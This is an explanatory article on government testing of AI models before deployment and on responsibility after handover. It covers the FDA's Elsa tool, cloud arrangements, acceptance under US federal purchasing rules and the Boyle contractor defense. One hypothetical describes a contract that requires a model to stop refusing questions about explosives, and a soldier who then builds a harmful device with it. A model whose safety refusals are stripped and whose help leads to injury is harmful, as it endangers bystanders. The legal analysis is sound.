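# Government testing of AI models before deployment, and who is responsible for a model after handover

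## What changes hands when a government buys an AI model

In government testing of AI models, a public body examines a model before anyone puts it to use. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to write text in reply to a request. Agencies test models they mean to buy, and a few governments also run evaluation bodies that test models no agency has ordered. After a purchase, the model often runs on computers its maker cannot access, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for it. The government's testing and approval may or may not relieve the company that trained the model of responsibility. Courts and contracting officers developed most of the law that would settle the question, at least in the United States, for military equipment and ordinary software before these models existed.

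Elsa, an AI assistant for staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is a fairly ordinary example of a government AI purchase. The FDA, which decides what medicines may go on sale, launched it on 2 June 2025. According to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), Anthropic trained the underlying model, Claude, the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa around it, and the system ran in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) cloud reserved for US government work. The FDA says its scientific reviewers piloted Elsa before the agency opened it to all staff, who now use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2025), a legal advocacy group, put the cost at $13.8 million for the original development and another $14.7 million to extend it across the agency.

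In this chain, Anthropic is the developer, Deloitte is the integrator (the contractor that builds a model into a working system) and the FDA is the agency. Handover is the point at which the government or its integrator takes over operating the model from the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes advanced AI in general as a similar chain, from model through computing hardware and application to deployment, and says no organisation controls all of it.

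Anthropic worked at a distance from the FDA staff who used its model. An anonymous FDA reviewer told the news outlet NOTUS that the agency did not want Anthropic's engineers to see its files, and that Anthropic could not place staff at the FDA because they lacked security clearances (*‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*). This is one account, but it fits what happened next, when the FDA changed the model inside its AI tool, Elsa, and kept the tool's name and users. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the FDA told staff in a banner on an internal site that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

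### Where the model runs

How much a developer can see and do after a sale depends mostly on whose computers run the model. In the simplest arrangement, an agency opens accounts on the developer's own service, and no model is handed over. The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), did something close to this when it offered ChatGPT to its whole workforce, as described in 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. Requests then normally go to machines that the developer runs or rents. The developer can in principle read them, swap in a new version of the model, tighten a filter or close the account, limited only by its contracts and its own settings. Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn companies that sell to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) that even a provider that does not train on a customer's data may still process or keep prompts, outputs and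 logs.

In a government cloud, a company other than the developer usually operates the model. AWS sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others through its Bedrock service, both commercially and in GovCloud. The developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that only AWS's own team operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see logs, prompts or outputs. AWS makes a stronger claim for GovCloud, that no operator, including AWS, can access prompts, outputs or weights while the model is answering.

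The developer still has some influence, because it can supply a new version and make monitoring a condition of access. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock must normally let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review. Anthropic does not receive the material, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock's general terms exempt some customers and can change. Earlier in 2026, Securosis, in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, accused AWS of breaking its guarantee that developers never saw customers' data. AWS now states that it shares none, though its documentation still lists, as a legacy option, a setting that would permit sharing.

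Microsoft leaves more of the monitoring to the buyer. As of mid-2025, it had not turned on all of its abuse monitoring in Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies, and it made customers responsible for detecting misuse. Its content filters were on by default, but customers could apply to have them modified.

Secret work runs on networks with no connection to the public internet. AWS added a government edition of Claude to its Secret region in November 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). A developer may be unable to see anything its model does on such networks. Anthropic told a US appeals court that it has neither visibility nor a "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

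Either the customer or the developer may be in charge of a disconnected system. Google sells a fully disconnected version of its cloud on hardware that it supplies, according to Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for it. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, a customer that runs the platform itself must install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice, and Google disclaims liability for harm that follows from a missed update. But Google offers the generative models on its agent platform, including its own, only where Google operates the installation. The customer sends requests through an interface and may not download any part of those models.

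Finally, the buyer can hold the model itself, on its own machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. OpenAI had said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install a model there for researchers from three laboratories. According to a passage from the news site Vox, reproduced in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights.

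Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and they are stored in ordinary files. Anyone who has them in usable form can run and alter the model, subject to the licence. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need models of this kind, which no vendor can withdraw and which officials can retrain on classified data without involving a vendor. But a government that works without a vendor also has no vendor to notice faults or send corrections.

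### What stays fixed and what does not

A delivered model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces them, and the model does not learn from the people who use it. Its wording may vary between replies because the software picks among likely words partly at random, but the odds behind that choice do not change over time.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, often the buyer's own documents, and produces a new set of weights. Under Google's terms, a customer that fine-tunes one of its models has sole access to the result, but Google owns the intellectual property in it. Other contracts leave ownership unsettled. The US government may claim weights that it paid a contractor to fine-tune as "developed under contract" even when the underlying model was entirely commercial, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026),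 and no regulation clearly settles whether that claim is valid. It is also unclear whether retraining or a version update after the award of a contract counts as routine maintenance or as a change outside the contract's scope.

Much of what a user sees comes from outside the model's weights. Elsa searches the FDA's document stores for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with prompt templates, which are standing instructions that frame each request. In May 2026 the FDA released a new version with web search and custom agents, by then running on Google's cloud, and began connecting it to a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff used to bring documents to Elsa one at a time. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) warns that a retrieval error can now spread through a whole review. An agency could make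 all of these additions without changing the weights, and each would change how the system behaves.

Runtime safeguards belong to the same outer layer. They are software around the running model that flags, records or blocks certain requests or outputs, such as a filter for violent content or a tool that removes personal details. A refusal learned in training is part of the weights and transfers with them, but a filter must be installed separately at the new site. Control over filters can also affect who is legally responsible for outputs. Google, for example, makes the customer solely responsible for any output that the customer creates or uses with safety filters modified or disabled, even if Google's staff made the change on the customer's instruction.

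A test result therefore applies only to one version of the weights used with one set of instructions, data, tools and filters. Chew and Yang, who advise the drug companies whose files Elsa handles, argued that the move to Gemini meant rebuilding and revalidating the whole system, since its parts were tuned to Claude's behaviour. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that public purchasing guidance increasingly stresses version control, the right to return to an earlier version and evaluation of new versions before deployment. However, the paper doubts that purchasing rules alone solve the problem.

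### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue over whether responsibility passes to the buyer may mean any of four things by "responsibility", and a real fault helps to distinguish them. The FDA reviewer who spoke to NOTUS had stopped using Elsa for letters that cite guidance to industry because Elsa invented guidance documents, one of them believable enough that colleagues searched the FDA's network for it. Suppose a letter citing an invented document had gone out, and a drug company had spent a year on a trial that no real guidance recommended.

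*Duty to fix faults.* Anthropic may owe a repair if the fault lies in the weights, and Deloitte may owe one if it lies in the instructions or the search. The contract sets the limits of the duty. For example, Google warrants its disconnected cloud software for one year and promises a repair, replacement or refund, unless the customer has modified the software or waited more than 30 days after discovering the fault to report it. Even a developer with a duty to fix a fault will struggle to diagnose it without access to the system.

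The agency may have a claim for money under the contract if it did not get what it paid for. Suppliers commonly cap this liability. For features still in preview, Google's cap is $25,000 or the agreement's general limit, whichever is lower. The claim may also weaken after acceptance, when the government formally agrees that the delivered goods or services meet the contract. Separately, a contractor that overstated a model's accuracy to win the work risks penalties under the False Claims Act, a US law against false claims for government money.

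*Liability to injured third parties.* Neither the drug company in the example nor the patients waiting for its medicine signed a contract with Anthropic or Deloitte. Whether they could recover anything, and from whom, depends on the law of negligence and defective products and on the legal protections that governments and their contractors have. The supplier and the agency cannot sign away an outsider's claim, but they can agree on which of them bears the cost. They do this through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover the other's losses or legal liability.

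*Public accountability.* Officials chose to use the model and must justify that choice to courts, legislators and the public. The Center for Reproductive Rights sent its request for records about Elsa to the FDA, not Anthropic. Chew and Yang expect that if Claude and Gemini had produced inconsistent analyses of the same application, a company unhappy with the decision could challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of decisions that involve advanced AI, including those in secret programmes. The content of a record could be classified where necessary, but not the fact that it exists.

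A government's approval of a model may weaken a claim in one of these senses without affecting the others. An agency can be fully accountable for a decision and still have a valid claim against its supplier. A developer that owes the agency nothing may still owe something to a third party.

### Four questions for any purchase

Responsibility for a model after handover depends on who tested it, who could see it in use, who could change it, and who would pay for harm.

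An account of the testing has to include what the testers examined, what they were looking for, and whether they had the version and set-up that staff later used. HHS told NOTUS that Elsa's pilot and later rollouts had markedly improved efficiency, but a tool can save time and still invent documents.

Both the agency and the developer may lack visibility into prompts, outputs, logs and incident reports. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the standard fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for state and local governments, cites research showing that public agencies often lack meaningful visibility into what they buy. It adds that officials struggle to interpret the vendors' answers. The developer may learn of a bad output only if the customer reports it.

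One party may be able to change a model while another has permission to. A buyer that holds the weights may be able to retrain them but have no licence to do so, and a developer may have the right to correct its model but no access to the computers it runs on. Who has the ability or the permission can also differ for the weights, the instructions, the connected data and the filters.

A court judgment, where one exists, determines who pays for an injury. Otherwise, it depends on the warranty, the liability cap, any indemnity, and the legal protections of the government and its contractors. The party at fault does not always pay. A supplier that loses a lawsuit may recover the money from the agency, and if the law shields both, the injured person bears the loss.

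## What acceptance does under US federal purchasing rules

Whether a US agency can make a supplier repair a faulty model or refund part of the price depends on what the contract promised and whether the agency has accepted the model. Acceptance is separate from testing, and an agency can do either without the other. Acceptance moves more responsibility to the government than testing alone, which moves almost none. How much responsibility acceptance moves depends on which of two standard clauses the contract contains.

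Both clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by federal agencies. In 2025, following an executive order, the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the rulebook, began posting replacement text part by part. Agencies put that text into effect through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. The Department of Energy (2025), for example, switched to the new rules for commercial purchases on 3 November 2025. Virtually all agencies have adopted the replacement texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and for now they buy under them. The Council proposed the commercial rules as a formal regulation on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final version. The rules on inspection and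 acceptance were not in that batch or in the June batch listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

### Buying a commercial model

Agencies must buy commercial products and services where these meet their needs, and a general-purpose model sold to the public would normally count as commercial. These purchases use clause 52.212-4, and its rewritten text is in the FAR Council's *Part 12* (2026).

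The seller tests first. As far as practicable, agencies should let the seller of a commercial product test it under the seller's existing quality system. For commercial services, agencies rely on the seller for all the testing needed. The seller may then offer only what conforms to the contract, and the government may inspect or test it but does not have to.

A contracting officer, the official who can commit the agency, then accepts or rejects the model. Under the FAR Council's *Part 46* (2025), acceptance means that an authorised official takes ownership of "existing identified supplies" or approves specific services as performance of the contract. If the seller gets no timely notice of rejection, the law may in some cases imply acceptance. An agency may knowingly accept a model that falls short of the contract's requirements, for reasons of urgency or economy. If the shortfall is serious,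 the contracting officer needs technical advice that the model is safe and will do its job, and must obtain a lower price or some other benefit in return.

After acceptance, the agency can still require the contractor to repair or replace defective goods, or redo a defective service, at no extra cost. If that is impossible or would not fix the defect, the agency can seek a price reduction. But it must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it, and before any substantial change in the item's condition that the defect did not cause. An agency that keeps no logs of a model's behavior may run out of time to act on a fault it should have noticed. An agency that fine-tunes a model's weights has arguably changed their condition, and may lose the right to send them back.

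The seller also warrants that the items are merchantable, which roughly means fit for the ordinary uses of goods of their kind, and that they are fit for the particular purpose the contract describes. An agency therefore has very little to enforce if the contract describes a "general-purpose assistant" rather than a specific use such as "drafting letters that cite agency guidance."

Once the agency has accepted the items, the seller does not owe it consequential damages for their defects, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages cover losses from using a faulty product, as opposed to the cost of the product itself. If a model invented the guidance behind a batch of letters, these losses would probably include the staff hours spent finding and withdrawing the letters, and any money the agency paid out because of them. The seller would still owe a repair or a price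 reduction.

That limit covers only what the seller owes the government. Suits by injured outsiders follow other rules, covered in the section on Boyle v. United Technologies. A seller that loses such a suit cannot use its terms of service to make the agency pay. Many software terms require the customer to indemnify the vendor, but such a term does not bind an agency if it would breach the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Act stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided, unless a statute expressly authorises the promise. The seller, however, must indemnify the government against claims that performing the contract infringed a patent, trademark or copyright, which could matter for models trained on copyrighted text.

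The parties may tailor the paragraphs on acceptance, warranty and liability to match customary commercial practice, because none of them implements a statute. A seller may not need to negotiate those paragraphs directly, because some parts of the contract override others. The schedule, which lists what the agency is buying, comes first. Addenda, where a software licence normally goes, rank above the standard paragraphs on acceptance and warranty, and the specification comes last. A disclaimer in the developer's licence can therefore override both the standard warranty and a performance figure in the specification. An agency that wants an error rate to bind the seller should put it in the schedule.

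### When acceptance is final

The other clause, 52.246-2, is for fixed-price purchases of supplies, generally above a set value. Contracting officers need special permission to add it to a commercial purchase. The clause could cover a model that a contractor builds to a military specification. The rewritten Part 46 still calls for the clause, published in the FAR as *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996).

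The contractor must run an inspection system acceptable to the government, keep records of every inspection and offer only goods that passed. The government may test at any time and place, including during manufacture, but does not have to. The contractor remains responsible for any defect found before acceptance, even if an earlier government test missed it.

Acceptance is "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Any other defect that existed at acceptance is a patent defect, and the agency normally cannot hold the developer responsible for it. Fraud would cover a developer that knew its model failed on some class of requests and reported that it did not. Tribunals generally understand a gross mistake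 amounting to fraud as a serious error, made without intent to deceive, that leads the government to accept goods it should have refused. A developer that carelessly delivered one version of the weights with another version's test report might have made such a mistake.

If one of these exceptions applies, the government can make the contractor correct or replace the goods at no increase in price, or repay a fair part of the price. If the contractor fails to do so and still has not complied within 10 days of a further notice, the government may get the work done elsewhere and charge the contractor. That last remedy may be of little use for a model that only the developer can retrain.

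A warranty is the main way a contract can provide otherwise. Except in construction contracts, it must apply despite inspection and acceptance. Under the FAR Council's criteria, contracting officers deciding whether to ask for a warranty consider how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance, how much harm a defect could do and how hard it would be to trace responsibility. All three favour a warranty for language models, though difficulty tracing responsibility also makes a warranty harder to enforce. If the government specified the design, the warranty usually covers only materials, workmanship and conformity to the specification. If the contractor designed the item, the warranty also covers whether the design is useful. Since developers design their models, a full warranty would cover much more than whether the weights were copied faithfully.

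For many other goods, the government acts as its own insurer after acceptance and generally does not hold contractors liable when a defect damages other government property. That policy excludes commercial products and information technology, so it would cover few AI purchases.

### A thousand clean prompts

Suppose an agency buys a model to draft letters that cite official guidance, the task in which Elsa invented documents. Before accepting the model, the agency tests it on 1,000 questions drawn independently and at random from those its staff are likely to ask, and finds no invented citations.

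If the model fails on a share p of such questions, its chance of answering 1,000 in a row correctly is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.003, and lower when p is higher. If the model passes all 1,000, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n.

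At 100,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.3% means about 300 invented citations daily. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 questions would pass this test 37% of the time, and would then produce about 100 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that failures average no more than one a day, the agency would need about 300,000 questions without a failure. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the real ones and that the graders notice every invented citation. FDA staff reportedly found one of Elsa's inventions believable, so the graders may well miss some.

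Two months after acceptance, someone finds an invented citation in a letter. Suppose first that the contract contains the fixed-price supply clause.

The agency will argue that the defect was latent. It will say that the fault must have existed at acceptance, because the weights have not changed, and that a careful test missed it. This argument is stronger for rarer faults. If the model invents a citation once in 10,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions would have less than a 10% chance of catching the fault.

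The seller will argue that the agency should have caught the invented references. They are a well-known weakness of language models, and asking a model 30,000 questions, enough for a 95% chance of catching that fault, is far easier than taking an engine apart. But someone has to check the 30,000 answers, and the amount of work involved probably determines whether a larger test was reasonable. There is no established number of prompts that a reasonable buyer must try. An agency gains nothing by testing less, because the legal standard is what a reasonable inspection would have found, regardless of what the agency actually did. If the agency's test turned up failures and it accepted the model anyway, the defect was not latent.

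Both arguments depend on an invented citation being a defect, and it may not be one. Goods fail to conform when they are defective in material or workmanship or do not meet the contract's requirements. If the contract required only access to a named model, and that model behaves as it always has, the seller has delivered what it promised, even if the model produces 300 invented citations a day. For commercial AI, this is probably the agency's biggest obstacle. The warranty of fitness helps only if the contract clearly described the purpose.

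A usable standard would specify an error rate, the kind of questions it applies to and a method of grading. Suppose the schedule allowed one invented citation in 10,000 answers. A rate of 0.3% would be thirty times that and clearly a breach, but a single letter with an invented citation would not prove one, so the agency would need logs and someone to grade a sample of them.

Under the commercial clause, acceptance is not conclusive, so the difference between latent and patent defects matters less. How well the agency tested the model instead affects the deadline for complaining about a defect. If a competent pilot would have exposed the fault, the reasonable time for complaining may have started then.

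### What sellers report about their models

An agency needs some idea of how a model performs before it can write a sensible standard, and the rules for commercial purchases steer it towards the seller for that information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* examined how much sellers provide in the fact sheets they fill in for state and local governments, rather than federal agencies. The standard form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, and has 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, performance and intended use.

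The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for about 20 hours in all, took part in the coalition's meetings, and collected 39 completed fact sheets. Two researchers separately scored each sheet on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled their differences by discussion. The scale measures how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true.

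Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. For training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, and one vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Of the 21 sheets that gave no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number for it. Some vendors offered business figures instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Vendors that did report results often did not say what they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none used a public dataset.

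The interviews suggest why. Completed sheets go into a searchable public registry, and vendors treat them partly as advertising, while also worrying about legal risk and competitors. The coalition mostly checks sheets for completeness, not accuracy. Some buyers wanted technical detail on training data, but one buyer said that how the AI worked did not matter to them as long as it solved the problem. The researchers conclude that fact sheets help start a conversation, but that agencies also need other evidence, such as their own tests or a third party's.

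The sample is small, and many of the vendors interviewed were firms of 50 people or fewer that sell finished applications, so it is weak evidence of what the largest developers disclose. Still, an agency could not turn a claim of "90% response accuracy" into a contract term without knowing which questions were used, and a seller would find it hard to breach such a vague claim.

### A new version after award

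Developers replace models every few months, but a contract may run for years. Acceptance of one version does not obviously cover the next, because the official accepted existing, identified supplies and the new weights did not exist then. The 1,000 clean prompts also bound only the old version's failure rate. If the new version invents citations more often, that fault cannot be a latent defect in the old weights, because it was not in them.

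The contract's wording largely determines how a model update is treated. If the contract names a particular version, the commercial clause requires a written agreement between the parties to change that term, and the new weights look like a new delivery for the agency to inspect and accept or reject. If it promises access to whatever model the developer currently offers, an update is part of the seller's performance. The agency then approves the service as it is provided, and the quality of last month's answers does not show whether this month's conform to the contract. An update may also fall outside the contract's scope, in which case the agency might have to make a new purchase. Lawyers raised this question in the National Law Review, and it remains unsettled.

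An agency that allows an update without reviewing it may accept it by silence. It may also lose its claim about a defect in the old version, because replacing that version counts as a substantial change unless the defect prompted the replacement. Contracts can address these risks by requiring notice of each update, along with the version controls that purchasing guidance already stresses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has proposed an AI-specific clause, covered in a later section.

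### False claims and what the government knew

The False Claims Act applies whether or not the agency has accepted the model. It penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. A liable seller pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a private whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the case does not require proof that the seller intended to defraud the government. The commercial clause's bar on consequential damages is no defence, because the liability comes from the statute, not the contract.

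Lawyers writing in the National Law Review list the statements about AI most likely to get a contractor into legal trouble. They include inflated accuracy figures, suggestions that a model has passed tests in settings where it was never tested, silence about known limitations and false accounts of the training data. A contractor also takes a serious risk if it licenses a commercial model, calls it "purpose-built" and bills for development hours that nobody worked. The lawyers say the Justice Department has already pursued this kind of conduct and is stepping up enforcement over AI.

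In the example, a seller that reports "no failures in 1,000 test questions" is telling the truth, but that result does not support a claim of "99.99% reliable". It supports a figure of about 99.7%, and showing 99.99% would take about 30,000 questions without a failure. Whether claiming 99.99% anyway is reckless would depend on what else the seller knew, including any worse results from its own tests.

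The government's testing can weaken such a case in two ways. First, it can help show that the false statement did not matter. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), a case about unqualified staff at a mental health clinic, the Supreme Court held that a requirement must be material to the decision to pay. If the government pays in full while actually knowing that the seller broke the requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Second, a seller that disclosed a problem, and billed after officials approved the arrangement, is hard to portray as knowingly deceiving them. A federal appeals court reasoned along these lines in United States ex rel. Durcholz v. FKW (1999).

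Both arguments protect the seller only against faults the government actually knew about. Suppose the agency's test had found five invented citations, and the agency had accepted the model and paid. The seller would have a strong answer to a claim about invented citations, but a much weaker one to a claim about a security flaw that nobody tested for. If the test had found nothing, it would do little to protect a seller that had seen failures in its own trials and kept quiet, because the government would not have known about them.

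The outcome is less clear when another part of government has the knowledge, such as an evaluation body that tested the model and shared its findings with the developer but not with the contracting officer who approved payment. A seller that wants to rely on what the government knew should send those findings to the contracting officer before billing.

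## Boyle v. United Technologies: when government approval protects the supplier

Acceptance settles what a supplier owes the agency that bought its goods. Anyone else injured by the goods has to sue under state law, usually for negligence or a defective product. A supplier can sometimes defeat such a suit with the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1988 in a case about a military helicopter. No court appears to have applied the defense to a language model yet, so its effect on AI developers has to be inferred from cases about helicopters, earplugs and firefighting foam.

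### The crash and the ruling

On 27 April 1983, a US Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and he drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter.

He claimed under Virginia law that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the automatic flight control system, which then malfunctioned, and that it had badly designed the escape hatch. The hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was under water, and other equipment obstructed the handle. The jury awarded $725,000 without saying which claim it accepted.

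A federal appeals court overturned the award. It found that the father had not proved that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, caused the malfunction. Anyone suing over a model that both its developer and an agency had altered could have the same trouble proving whose changes caused the harm. The court also held that federal law protected Sikorsky, as a military contractor, from liability for the hatch.

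In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this kind of defense by five votes to four, although Congress had never enacted one. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether any reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky failed to qualify for the defense.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion starts from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence but not for their discretionary decisions, which involve policy judgment. Scalia reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment is such a decision because officials may trade some safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could make manufacturers pay for that choice, manufacturers would raise their prices, and the government would then be paying for a decision that Congress had shielded from lawsuits.

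On this reasoning, a supplier needs protection only where state law conflicts with something the government chose. Scalia gave two examples of purchases that would not qualify. In the first, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can add it and still meet the contract. In the second, an official orders stock helicopters by model number that happen to have hatches opening outwards. The government has no significant interest in the hatch, so the manufacturer is no better protected than if it had sold the helicopter to a private buyer.

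The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved specifications for it that were reasonably precise;
2. the equipment matched what the government had approved; and
3. the supplier told the government of any danger in its use that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. Without the third, a supplier would have an incentive to hide a danger, because reporting it might lose the contract and hiding it would bring no liability.

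The Court rejected a stricter version of the defense, which would have required a contractor that did more than minimal design work to warn the government, point out safer alternatives and get clear authorisation to proceed. A supplier can therefore design the equipment itself and still qualify. Otherwise, the defense would be of little use to AI developers, who do nearly all the design work on their models.

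It is less clear whether the defense covers suppliers to civilian agencies. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, warned that the majority's reasoning applied to any made-to-order product, even the Postal Service's old mail cars. The Ninth Circuit has since limited the defense to military equipment, while the Third Circuit, in Carley v. Wheeled Coach (1993), extended it to the maker of an ambulance. The suppliers of a civilian tool such as the FDA's Elsa might therefore have the defense in one part of the country and not in another.

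### Two models for a bomb-disposal team

Suppose the Army wants an assistant that answers its bomb-disposal teams' questions about old munitions. It could order a commercial model by name and use it unchanged, or it could pay the developer to fine-tune that model on Army manuals, under a written specification that also requires the developer to stop the model from refusing questions about explosives. In either case, a team clearing an old shell from a farm follows a wrong instruction from the model, and the shell explodes and injures the farmer, who sues the developer.

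The farmer first needs a claim under state law, and it is unsettled whether a model counts as a product for this purpose. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers in any state that adopted it, except where a third party had substantially altered the model. The developer might therefore not be liable if an integrator had done the fine-tuning. The bill would also make the adequacy of pre-deployment testing a factor in deciding whether a model is defective. But a state cannot remove the Boyle defense, because it is federal law and overrides conflicting state law.

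### Whether testing counts as approval

The commercial model is much like the stock helicopter, because the Army ordered the model by name and had no say in how the developer trained it.

The closest real case concerns the Combat Arms earplug, which Aearo Technologies began selling to the Army in the late 1990s. 3M bought Aearo in 2008, and veterans with hearing loss later sued. 3M argued that it had designed the plug in close collaboration with the military. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, Judge M. Casey Rodgers found too little evidence for this defense. The design "came into existence without any input from the Army", Rodgers wrote, according to the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit*. The Army had never asked for design proposals or settled the plug's details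 with competing bidders. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the litigation. A developer whose model was already on general sale when the Army ordered it would face the same objection, that the Army had no part in the design.

Suppose the Army tested the commercial model on 1,000 questions about munitions before deploying it, and found no wrong answers. Officials learned how the model behaved on those questions, but they did not choose or consider any feature of its design. A clean result may hurt the developer's case, because no officer could have weighed a fault the testers never saw. In Trevino v. General Dynamics (1989), a case about divers who died in a chamber on a Navy submarine, a federal appeals court held that an official's signature on the contractor's drawings was not enough without a real review of the design.

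The developer has a better argument if the test did find the fault. Courts have sometimes treated the government's continued use of a product as approval, if officials knew its defects. If the test turned up 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and an officer wrote that the model was still worth deploying, that looks much more like the kind of decision Boyle protects. Makers of firefighting foam made this argument in a large group of pollution cases. According to Water Online (2022), it did not win them an early ruling because continued use counts only if the government fully understood the risks, and a manufacturer that misled officials by withholding them cannot rely on the defense.

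### Specifying what a model learns

The developer has a stronger case with the fine-tuned model, at least on refusals. The Army asked for the change in writing because disposal teams need to ask how explosives work. Suppose a soldier used the model's instructions to build a device that hurt someone, and the victim argued that the model should have refused. State law would then require a refusal that the contract forbade, which is the same kind of conflict as the one over the hatch.

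But the farmer was injured because the model gave a wrong answer, not because it failed to refuse. The Army never asked for wrong answers, and the developer could have tried to make the model more accurate without breaching the contract, so this case is closer to the air conditioner example.

The foam cases show how narrowly a judge may read a specification. The Navy issued a military specification for the foam in 1969. 3M's version contained the chemical PFOS, and when 3M left the market, other firms supplied foams that could break down into a related chemical, PFOA, according to Carrier Management (2022). The manufacturers said they had built what the military specified. The judge found that the specification did not require either chemical, and held that it was not reasonably precise, as the defense requires.

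It is hard to say what would count as a reasonably precise specification for a model's behaviour. An engineering drawing fixes which way a hatch opens, and an official can see that on the page. A model's weights come from training, and nobody chooses them one by one. A contract could identify the weights exactly by a checksum, a short code computed from the file, but an official who approves a file of billions of numbers has not considered any particular feature in it. A contract could instead set out the training data and method, which an official can review, but these may still produce faults that nobody foresaw. Or it could require measurable results, such as refusing fewer than 1% of the questions on a list and answering 98% correctly. Results are the easiest to check, but like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, they leave the developer free to choose how to reach them.

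A court would probably treat the instruction about refusals as precise enough, but most of the model's other behaviour as the developer's own work. The defense would then cover only some of the model's behaviours, even though they all come from one set of weights.

### Conforming to the specification

The commercial model may have no government specification to conform to, only the developer's own description of its product. The fine-tuned model does have a government specification, and whether it meets that specification is partly a statistical question.

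If the specification allows 2% wrong answers and the teams ask 5,000 questions a year, a model that just meets the specification will give about 100 wrong answers a year. The developer will say that the Army accepted those 100 errors when it accepted the rate. The farmer will say that the Army tolerated a rate, but no officer ever considered this error, in which the model mistook one type of fuse for another. The farmer's argument seems better to the extent that the condition is meant to protect decisions officials actually made. It is weaker if the Army's testers had recorded the model confusing fuses and the Army deployed it anyway.

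If the true error rate was 4%, the model did not conform to the specification, and the defense fails even if the Army's approval was careful. The defense also fails if the developer delivered the wrong version of the weights.

The farmer's case is harder if the Army added its own document store or changed the instructions after delivery, because the developer will blame those changes for the wrong answer. The farmer would have to show that the developer was responsible, and might have no access to the logs. Boyle's father failed to show that the manufacturer was responsible for the alleged defect in the flight control system.

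### What the developer has to disclose

The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer has no duty under Boyle to warn about faults it has not discovered. This oddly favors developers that test very little. In practice, large developers test their models extensively before release and hear about more faults from other customers afterwards.

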